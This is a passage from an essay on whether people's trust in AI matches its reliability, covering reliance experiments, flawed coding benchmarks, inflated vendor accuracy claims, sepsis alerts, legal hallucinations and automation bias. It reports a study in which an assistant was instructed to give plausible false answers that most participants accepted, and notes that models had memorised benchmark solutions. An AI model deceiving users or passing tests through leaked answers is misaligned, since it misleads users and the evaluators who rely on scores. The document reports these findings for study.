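Separate results also require larger tests. If a test of 100 moles includes only 20 unusual ones, an accuracy of about 58% on those 20 has a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points. With 200 unusual moles, the margin falls to about seven points. The figures can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that because users have learned where the old version of a system failed, an update can lead them to accept or reject advice at the wrong times, even if it makes the system more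 accurate overall.

Warnings about particular cases have had some success. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people corrected a model's price estimate more when warned that the apartment was unusual. Telling people about a system's general weaknesses may help less. In a skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, participants did not become more cautious after learning that small distortions could change the system's answers.

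Training is another option. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied how teaching people about machine learning affects how much they rely on it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested practice with feedback. Its 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system that highlighted influential words. Some participants first practised on eight reviews by looking for mistakes in the advice and highlighting, then learned which ones they had missed.

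The practice made people rely on the system less, but it did not help them estimate its accuracy or rely on it more appropriately. He and colleagues think that seeing the system's weaknesses early led people to underestimate it. The choice of practice cases probably contributed, because the system was wrong on four of the eight. Anyone who took these cases as typical would conclude that it was no better than chance. Practice that includes many failures can show people what mistakes look like, but they also need to know how common those mistakes are.

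Learning from ordinary cases may take a long time. Zhang and colleagues gave all participants 20 practice cases with feedback, then told them after each of the 40 main cases whether they and the AI had been right. Even so, people who saw no confidence scores did not noticeably learn to rely on the AI less in the cases where it was weak. The scores showed people immediately where the AI was weak, though they added one more number to read.

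### Answering first

Users can also create a warning signal of their own by answering before they see the system's answer. Agreement between the two answers is then a reason for more trust, and disagreement a reason for less. How useful this is depends on the user's skill. Suppose that a system is right 90% of the time, there are two possible answers, and the user and the system make mistakes independently:

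| | User right 60% of the time | User right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in 100 cases | 42 | 22 |
| System's accuracy when they agree | 93% | 98% |
| System's accuracy when they disagree | 86% | 61% |
| System's mistakes that cause a disagreement | 6 of 10 | 8.5 of 10 |

For the less skilled user, disagreement is a weak signal that the system is wrong, because the system is still right in 86% of these cases. The more skilled user can find most of the system's mistakes by looking more closely at 22 cases. But disagreement is less useful if the user and the system tend to make the same mistakes, as people and the AI did in the income experiment. Agreement can then be falsely reassuring, as it was in Lu and Yin's experiment.

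Answering first can also make people too attached to their own view. In Cohen and colleagues' first picture-puzzle experiment, the odds that a student would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI fell by about 42% with each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale. The group was fairly confident despite failing most of the puzzles, so confidence was a weak reason for students to keep their own answers.

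Most experiments on reliance have everyone answer first so that researchers can measure switching, so they cannot show whether answering first improves decisions. It might, because people in the apartment experiments seemed to look at an apartment more closely when they priced it first. But users then have to do the whole task themselves every time, which removes much of the reason for using the system. A dermatologist might accept this for a suspicious mole, but a layperson who cannot judge moles would add little more than a guess.

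## Whether a published figure holds, and who stands behind it

A layperson who cannot judge moles has to rely on whoever tested the app. In most experiments the tester is a researcher with no reason to exaggerate, but elsewhere the accuracy figure usually comes from the company that sells the system. Some companies may invent their numbers. More often, the figure is misleading even though it was calculated correctly. The test cases may be unlike the user's, or the system may have seen the answers in training. The grading may be faulty, the product may have changed since the test, or the seller may have chosen the measure that makes the system look best.

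### A coding test that stopped working

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to promote new models. Each problem comes from a real bug or request in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and has to change the code. It passes if the changed code passes all the automated tests, which the model has not seen.

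OpenAI released the SWE-bench Verified problem set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 older problems and removed the unsuitable ones. The company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the test independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

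One reason was the grading. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. In 59.4% of them, the engineers found faults that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible. Some tests accepted only one way of fixing a bug. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another problem, the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

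These faults affect 82 problems, or 16.4% of the set. A programmer who solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so there was almost no room for honest improvement.

The other reason was contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The 12 projects are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model referred to a later version of the project that had introduced this setting.

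OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only the problem's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen part of the test, though it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores.

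Faulty tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, so a score of 80.9% could understate or overstate skill. Tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests, and would have rejected many of them. A company that buys a coding tool for its score may therefore get code that passes the tests but that its own engineers would reject.

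A score also depends on the software around the model. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the program through which models read files and run commands, and scores rose significantly although the models were the same. Settings affect scores even in simpler tests. The Decoder describes an analysis in which one model scored from 74% to 80% on a set of science questions, depending on how the testers configured it. A published score may therefore not apply to users whose product has different settings.

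### Replacing the test

When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer set called SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems in the newer set are broken too. An automated review with a final human check identified 200 of the 731 public problems as broken, and a separate group of engineers identified 249.

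The best score on this set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some are easy to pass because their tests miss incomplete fixes. To pass others, the model has to guess or remember a requirement that the description leaves out. So at least part of the 80.3% doesn't measure the ability to solve the stated problem.

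OpenAI's audit implicated its own models as well, and other researchers can inspect the public problems. This matters because OpenAI competes on these tests, and outsiders might wonder whether it abandons the ones that no longer favour it. Tests outside programming have faults too. The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics* describes how 29 experts reviewed 445 papers on tests for language models and found weaknesses in almost all of them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) draws on about 100 studies and identifies commercial pressure as a cause alongside the technical ones, since companies gain from a record score even if it means little.

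Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, requirements that the tests assume but the problem descriptions omit, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the problems that pass these checks. Epoch AI has begun to do some of this work for others, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announces its programme of independent reviews of AI tests. Journalists and buyers could read such audits, though a layperson still would not.

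### 98% on the wrong kind of text

Test cases unlike real use led to a legal case against Workado, which sold a program that judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised the program as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Workado of misleading consumers.

According to the FTC complaint, Workado used a model that other developers had trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, but told customers that the training data also included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Workado relied on the test results those developers had published online and never tested the model on marketing copy or the other everyday writing that its customers submitted. The product was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, according to the FTC announcement.

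If the 98% came from scholarly abstracts, it may have been correct for them. A customer with a blog post could not have known this from the percentage, and the false description of the training data would have hidden the problem from a customer who asked. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* gives the 53% as 53.2% and describes it as the share of AI-written texts that the program recognised. That would be its sensitivity, and the program would be no better than a coin toss only if it also flagged about half of the human texts.

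The Commission approved a final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* notes that Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing. The order bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must also keep that evidence, email customers about the case and file yearly compliance reports. The order puts the burden of proof on the seller, but it came after customers had paid for the product.

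### One serious mistake in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below one in 100,000, which is the same limit.

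A severe-mistake rate below one in 100,000 summaries is very hard to establish. If testers check *n* summaries and find no severe mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. A test of 1,000 summaries with no severe mistakes would therefore show only that the rate was probably below three in 1,000. To support a rate below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe mistakes. At five minutes per summary, a clinician would need 25,000 hours to check them, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

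The company could also have counted mistakes per sentence or per fact, which would make the rate smaller. Somebody has to decide which mistakes are "severe". A hospital cannot interpret the rate without knowing these choices.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces and called the company's advertised rates "likely inaccurate". The state did not announce a measured rate, so outsiders can't tell from this case how often the software produced fabricated information. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. Healthcare Dive reports that the company paid no money in the settlement.

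The agreement deals mainly with what the number means. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must either explain its measures clearly in its advertising, including how it calculates them, or have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. The agreement lasts five years, although the company told The HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one. A clear definition lets others check a figure but doesn't confirm that the figure is accurate.

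### Sepsis alerts in Michigan

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a program from the medical records software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic told hospitals that the program had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, so it should give a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the program on their own hospital's records and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They found an AUC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would achieve. With an alert threshold in the range that Epic recommended, these were the results for 38,455 hospital stays:

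| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The program missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It still classified almost 80% of the stays correctly, because most patients did not have sepsis. A program that never raised an alert would have been right about 93% of them. Even the correct alerts were often of little use, because only 183 of them were for patients who had not already received timely antibiotics.

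A program's measured accuracy depends heavily on when testers look at its scores. In a later Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the program ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they included scores from the entire hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they stopped at the point when a doctor ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a culture already suspects an infection, and the program can pick up that suspicion from the records, so a high accuracy figure can come from a program that mostly repeats what the staff already know.

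Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled the program, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Hospitals had relied on the program for years before an outside team published a test this large.

### Legal research without hallucinations

Lawyers had a particular reason to want a reliable tool, since some had filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Legal publishers offered AI tools that look up real documents before writing an answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and its competitors made similar promises.

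In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these tools on more than 200 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not drop any that gave inconvenient results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the researchers' own summary, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34%. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, did worse, at 43%.

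LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that the linked citations would be real. The two sides meant different things by "hallucination-free". A tool can link to a real judgment and still misreport what the court decided, which a lawyer who read that term would probably not expect.

The equal hallucination rates of Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI also hid a large difference in accuracy. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer or none to more than 60% of the questions, so it answered fewer than 23% correctly, and over 40% of its complete answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI answered about 65% correctly, so only about a fifth of its complete answers were wrong.

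The researchers designed many of the questions to expose weaknesses, for instance by including a false assumption, so the rates may be lower for a lawyer's ordinary questions. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) notes that GPT-4 had a rate of 58% in earlier research with different questions.

Testers can be unfair to a product, but outsiders can correct this, as the response to the legal study shows. The study's first version tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's research tool, and critics objected that this was the wrong Thomson Reuters product for legal research. The company then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which did worse. The products have since changed, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study seems to describe older versions. The same caution applies to favourable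 figures in a company's old advertisements.

### Why outsiders ask for numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that experts often turn to strict quantification because outsiders distrust their judgement, not simply because it gives them better answers. A small, respected profession can ask outsiders to trust it, but when its members face powerful critics, they need a procedure that seems to leave no room for favouritism.

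British actuaries in the 1850s were secure enough to resist when a parliamentary committee wanted a uniform way of judging whether insurance companies were sound. They insisted that no formula could replace an experienced actuary. The US Army Corps of Engineers had less freedom. It had to show that the benefits of its dams and canals exceeded the costs, and railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies attacked its calculations. Over several decades, the engineers adopted increasingly detailed rules for what to count and how.

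Porter calls this mechanical objectivity. It appeals because anyone who follows the rules should get the same result. That makes it harder for an official to manipulate a result, but the rules may still measure the wrong thing. The engineers could consistently apply a rule for valuing recreation on a reservoir and still get the value wrong.

An automated coding test has the same strength and weakness. A company can't get a bad answer passed by arguing for it, so scores are comparable. But the test also fails good answers that use the wrong name for a function, even though an experienced maintainer would accept them. OpenAI needed engineers' judgement to find out that the test was faulty.

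Porter argues that people come to trust a number when critics who want to prove it wrong, and have the means to do so, fail. This fits the four cases well. The rates for legal research tools became more credible when a company with much to lose objected and the researchers tested again. The Michigan team could check Epic's claim because it had the hospital's records. Nobody outside Pieces seems to have been able to check its rates, which is why the dispute over them ended with a definition. A figure that only the seller can check deserves little more trust than the seller, even if it is precise.

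### Model cards, labels and independent tests

Most people will never check a number themselves, so developers and regulators have looked for ways to share the results of checks. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for, how its developers tested it, and how well it works for different groups of people and in different conditions. A card for the mole app would list its accuracy on phone photographs separately. That would help with the problem of test cases that differ from real use, but the developer usually writes the card, and readers need some expertise to notice what is missing. Research on model cards has concentrated on people who use models in their work. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), for example, Anamaria Crisan and colleagues studied how analysts without expertise in machine learning explored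 such a document. Such research is useful for designing better cards but provides little evidence about whether a card would change a patient's trust.

A certification label is simpler. An auditor examines the system, and the user sees only a seal. Two studies of its effect on ordinary people came to different conclusions. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 others who matched the US population. People said they would trust an AI system more and be more willing to use it if it had a label, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the system performed.

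In their 2024 experiment *In Seal We Trust?*, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal did not increase trust in general, but did so among participants who trusted the institution behind it. The studies differ in their methods, and people who are asked to consider a label may give it more weight than people who just see one on a screen. Still, the second result is what one would expect from Porter's argument, since someone who has never heard of the auditor would be relying on one unknown party instead of another.

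Neither study shows that labels make trust more accurate. To show that, researchers would have to label good systems but not bad ones and see whether people relied on the good ones. A label that any company could buy might raise trust just as much, and Jacovi and colleagues would call that trust unwarranted. Researchers could measure the value of independent testing directly by showing everyone the same accuracy figure and varying only whether the seller, a university or a government laboratory had measured it. If participants responded equally to all three, publishing independent results would not be enough to protect them from an advertiser's figures.

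### Trust in the companies

Surveys suggest that AI companies start with little goodwill. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the largest ones. In a US CNBC poll of people aged 18 to 34, cited in a Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей*, most respondents did not trust the nine AI leaders named to act responsibly with AI.

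Worry about AI has grown too. Staunstrup (2026), in *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron*, reports that the Pew Research Center found 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing role of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. But trust remains high in China and in parts of Asia and Latin America.

These questions are only loosely connected with accuracy. Someone may dislike a company because of its data centres or its effect on jobs and still believe its test results. Someone else may be more concerned about AI because it has become so capable. Distrust has not stopped people from using the products either. Stewart notes that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, another case of reliance growing without a matching growth in trust.

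Without an independent source, people can only believe a company's accuracy figure or ignore it, so distrusting the company does not lead them to better evidence. If they ignore the figure, a company that tests its system honestly gains no more trust than one that does not, and has less reason to pay for the tests.

### Waymo's crash record and fear of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a published safety record with public opinion over several years. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes how often they crash. The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks US drivers how they feel about riding in a self-driving vehicle.

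In December 2023 Waymo reported on its first 7.1 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.78 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 85%. But that rate amounts to only about three crashes over 7.1 million miles, so one or two more would have changed the result considerably. Much stronger evidence came from a later analysis of 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians.

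Waymo's employees carried out this research, though they published it in a scientific journal. US companies have to report such crashes to the government, so outsiders can check the number of crashes more easily than the estimate of how often human drivers would crash. That estimate has to allow for minor crashes that people never report, and for differences in where and when the cars drive. A study with the insurer Swiss Re avoided part of this problem by counting insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo faced two injury claims, compared with an expected 26 for human drivers. Waymo's staff took part in this study too, but an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk.

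Meanwhile, these were the answers in the AAA surveys:

| Survey | Afraid of riding in a self-driving vehicle | Would trust one |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 54% | 14% |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% |

Waymo's record was far better documented in 2025 than in 2021, yet slightly more people were afraid and about as many were willing to trust. But fear fell by seven points between 2023 and 2025, just when Waymo was publishing its strongest results. Someone could use the same table to argue that good safety figures win the public over or that they don't, depending on the starting year they chose.

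The surveys cannot show whether Waymo's figures affected people's fear of self-driving vehicles. They did not ask whether people had seen the figures, and most Americans live far from Waymo's taxis. The question also covers every kind of self-driving vehicle, so respondents may have been thinking of crashes in Teslas with driver assistance, or of Cruise, a competitor whose car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. The largest rise in fear came before that accident and before Waymo's report on 7.1 million miles, so neither can explain it. Each survey also questioned a different group of about a thousand people, so a change of two or three points may be due to chance.

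Even if trust had risen steadily as Waymo's cars drove more miles, people might have been responding to a ride, a friend's recommendation or the sight of the cars in traffic rather than to the crash record. Comparing cities with and without Waymo would not separate these influences, because the company chooses where to operate and residents encounter them all together. Researchers could isolate the effect of the crash figures by showing them to a random half of a survey sample, then offering everyone a free ride and comparing how many in each half accept.

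## What happens when trust exceeds reliability

A convincing safety record gives people a reason to stop watching a system closely. This is much of the record's value, since an app that assesses moles would save no time if every answer needed a second opinion. But people who trust a system more tend to check it less and find fewer of its mistakes, so they see less evidence that their trust is too high.

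Suppose a clinic uses a 90%-accurate system on 1,000 cases, and the staff check 100 of its answers. If each check has a 90% chance of exposing a mistake, they will find about nine of the system's 100 mistakes. Staff who assume that every other answer was right will conclude that the system is 99.1% accurate, and may check even less next month. They could avoid this by dividing the nine mistakes by the 100 answers they checked, which gives an error rate of 9%, close to the true 10%. But this works only if they choose the answers at random.

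### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction or recommendation, as when a doctor cancels a safe prescription because of a false alert. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared.

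*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with having no alerts, while incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn of a problem, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in the condition without alerts, because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the prescription was fine.

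*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, describes a similar problem with heart recordings. In one study, clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received drugs they did not need.

A good record can make such mistakes more likely. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and near the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the system classifies a case as normal. For the mole app, the equivalent answer is "harmless", which most users receive and which gives them the least reason to see a doctor.

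### A model of uncaught errors

A simple formula shows how accuracy and checking interact. It is an illustration, not a result from an experiment:

uncaught errors = N × (1 − a) × (1 − v × d)

Here N is the number of answers, a is the system's accuracy, v is the share of answers the user checks, and d is the chance that a check exposes a mistake. The first two terms give the number of mistakes the system makes, and the last gives the share that gets past the user. With 1,000 answers and a 90% chance of detection:

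| Accuracy | Share checked | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 100 | 72 | 28 |
| 95% | 80% | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| 95% | 49% | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| 95% | 10% | 50 | 4.5 | 45.5 |
| 98% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Replacing a 90% accurate system with a 95% accurate one halves the uncaught errors if users keep checking as before. If they check less than about half of the answers, the improvement disappears. If they check only a tenth, about 46 errors per 1,000 answers go uncaught, compared with 28 under the original system. A system more than 97.2% accurate would leave fewer errors uncaught than the original system with checking, even if nobody checked its answers.

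Checking fewer answers can be worth the extra uncaught errors. The user who checks 10% of the answers instead of 80% makes 700 fewer checks and misses 17.5 more errors, or one for every 40 checks skipped. If a check takes five minutes, the user saves more than three hours of work for each extra error. That may be reasonable when the errors are typos in an internal memo, but not when they are missed melanomas.

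The formula assumes that users check answers at random and never replace a right answer with a wrong one. People who can recognise doubtful answers will do better than it predicts. It also assumes that the chance of detecting an error is fixed, although a better system may make mistakes that are harder to spot. If that chance falls from 90% to 50%, users of a 95% accurate system will miss 30 errors per 1,000 answers even when they check 80% of them, slightly more than with the 90% accurate system.

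### A video assistant that began giving false answers

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when a previously helpful AI assistant becomes unreliable. They asked 917 people in the US and UK three rounds of three questions about news videos, which covered the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant with access to the videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, but in the third the researchers instructed it to give plausible false answers.

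Participants could have caught these by watching the relevant part of a video that lasted five minutes at most. Many did not. These are the approximate shares of correct answers for the longer videos:

| Help available | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive assistant | 81% | 20% |

With the deceptive assistant, participants answered about 60% of these questions without watching the relevant part, so only around 44% of all their answers were correct (0.4 × 81 + 0.6 × 20). Their confidence didn't reflect this low accuracy, averaging about 4.5 out of 5 with a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none.

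Participants checked less as the experiment went on. Between the first round and the third, the share who went straight to the assistant and skipped the relevant part of the video rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. Some people became suspicious of the false answers. For short videos, participants asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part on 15.7% of questions with the deceptive assistant, compared with 7.9% with the helpful one, but most of the deceptive assistant's answers still went unchecked.

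These people's trust in the assistant was understandable. It had answered six questions well, a wrong answer about a robbery would have had little effect on them, and the helpful version improved accuracy by 35 points among people who skipped the relevant part of a long video. Møller and colleagues stress that their result reflects trust built up by good service rather than a general response to deceptive assistants. The test was also unusually severe, because few real systems go from almost always right to almost always wrong. People chose whether to watch the video, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways.

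### Medical answers from GPT-3

Participants in the video experiment could check the answers, but patients who ask a chatbot about a symptom often cannot. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a health website. Four physicians rated the answers, and the researchers classed 56% as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. They then selected 30 answers of each kind and 30 written by doctors on the website.

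In one of three experiments, 96 lay people each read ten questions with answers from this collection, without knowing who or what had written them. They imagined themselves as the patient and judged the answers:

| Source of the answer | Rated as valid | Average trust (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
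| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People accepted the less accurate AI answers about as readily as the doctors' answers. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that people preferred the less accurate AI answers to the doctors'. In another experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half of the time but rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

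The writing may have increased participants' trust in the AI's answers. The doctors' answers were hasty forum posts, some with spelling mistakes, and participants said they found the AI's answers easier to understand. One patient asked if lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and described the usual treatment, a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", which a layperson could easily mistake for a careful answer.

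However, an answer could be labeled "low accuracy" even if, when asked whether it was accurate, one of the four physicians said "yes" and the other three said "maybe". The physicians also knew that they were rating an AI. When six other physicians rated the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the answers that lay people supposedly trusted too much may therefore have been more accurate than their label suggested. These problems cast less doubt on the broader finding that people who cannot judge an answer's content respond to how it reads.

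### Invented citations in court

Court records document many cases in which someone relied on false AI output. When lawyers ask a language model for precedents, it sometimes invents a court decision or attributes an invented quotation to a real one. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The database listed 712 cases in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the US, according to the legal data company Vaquill.

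By Vaquill's count, 885 of the US cases involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, with another 361 in 2026 by mid-October. Matthew Lee, an English barrister who keeps a similar list for the UK, had expected better technology to solve the problem. But his list grew from two or three known cases in February 2025 to 100 entries, including suspected and disputed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

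The model would predict this if lawyers were checking improved systems less, but the counts don't establish that they are. Lawyers also use AI more than before. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges may also have become better at spotting invented material. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database because the number of filings that use AI is unknown.

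One of the highest penalties came from an Oregon dispute between siblings over a family winery. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the plaintiffs' briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight fabricated quotations. The judge found no evidence that the lead lawyer had verified even the corrected version. The court ordered two lawyers to pay about $110,000 in fines and legal fees and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

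The judge thought the client had probably used AI to draft the briefs. If so, the lead lawyer relied on a client who relied on a chatbot. The local lawyer, who was supposed to take a meaningful part in the case, relied on the lead lawyer and did not review the later briefs. But misplaced trust cannot explain everything. According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*, the opposing side pointed out two invented cases in April 2025, and the next brief contained six more. The lead lawyer has since said that he never used AI, and the plaintiffs have appealed.

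*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a federal appeals court decision from February 2026, is a clearer example of a user missing errors. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod listed 16 fabricated quotations in a lawyer's brief. The court concluded that the lawyer had used AI and taken no steps to verify the facts, but it had no reason to doubt that she first learned of the mistakes from the court. It fined her $2,500, partly because her explanations were misleading. Elrod added that AI fabrications are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. A lawyer who checks only that each case exists will therefore miss more mistakes than before.

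Some checks are almost useless for catching errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer submitted screenshots of ChatGPT output stating that a case the model had made up was real.

### What people lose by rejecting good advice

Nobody keeps a database of cases that lawyers lost because they refused to use AI and missed a helpful precedent. Such losses are harder to see, but they can be just as large. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a user working alone is right 70% of the time. The user can also check the system's answers against a reliable source, with a 90% chance of exposing each mistake. These are the expected errors in 1,000 cases:

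| What the user does | Errors |
|---|---|
| Follows every answer but checks 80% of them | 28 |
| Follows every answer and checks none | 100 |
| Rejects 30% of the answers at random and decides those cases alone | 160 |
| Never uses the system | 300 |

In this example, careless trust leads to 72 more errors than careful use, while refusing to use the system leads to 272 more. Even rejecting three answers in ten causes more errors than accepting all of them blindly. The ranking would change for a user who was more accurate than the system.

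Several experiments show such losses. Carragher and colleagues' participants would have made almost four fewer mistakes per 100 face comparisons if they had always copied the system. Participants in He and colleagues' loan experiment lost about two right answers in ten. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts prevented more than half of the errors, so a doctor who turns the alerts off after a few false alarms loses that protection.

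Experts can also rely on AI too little. When the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study knew which answers came from the AI, they rated those answers significantly lower than the doctors' for accuracy, strength and completeness. This gap did not appear in the blind ratings. The evidence is preliminary, since the two groups contained only three and six physicians, but a doctor with the same bias might withhold good information from a patient in the belief that this was cautious.

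Too little trust can also keep people from learning that a system is more reliable than they think. If a loan officer turns down an applicant whom the system would have approved, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. The officer sees only the approved applicants who default, and may conclude that the system is too generous. Someone who stops using a system altogether won't find out if it improves.

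### Who pays for each mistake

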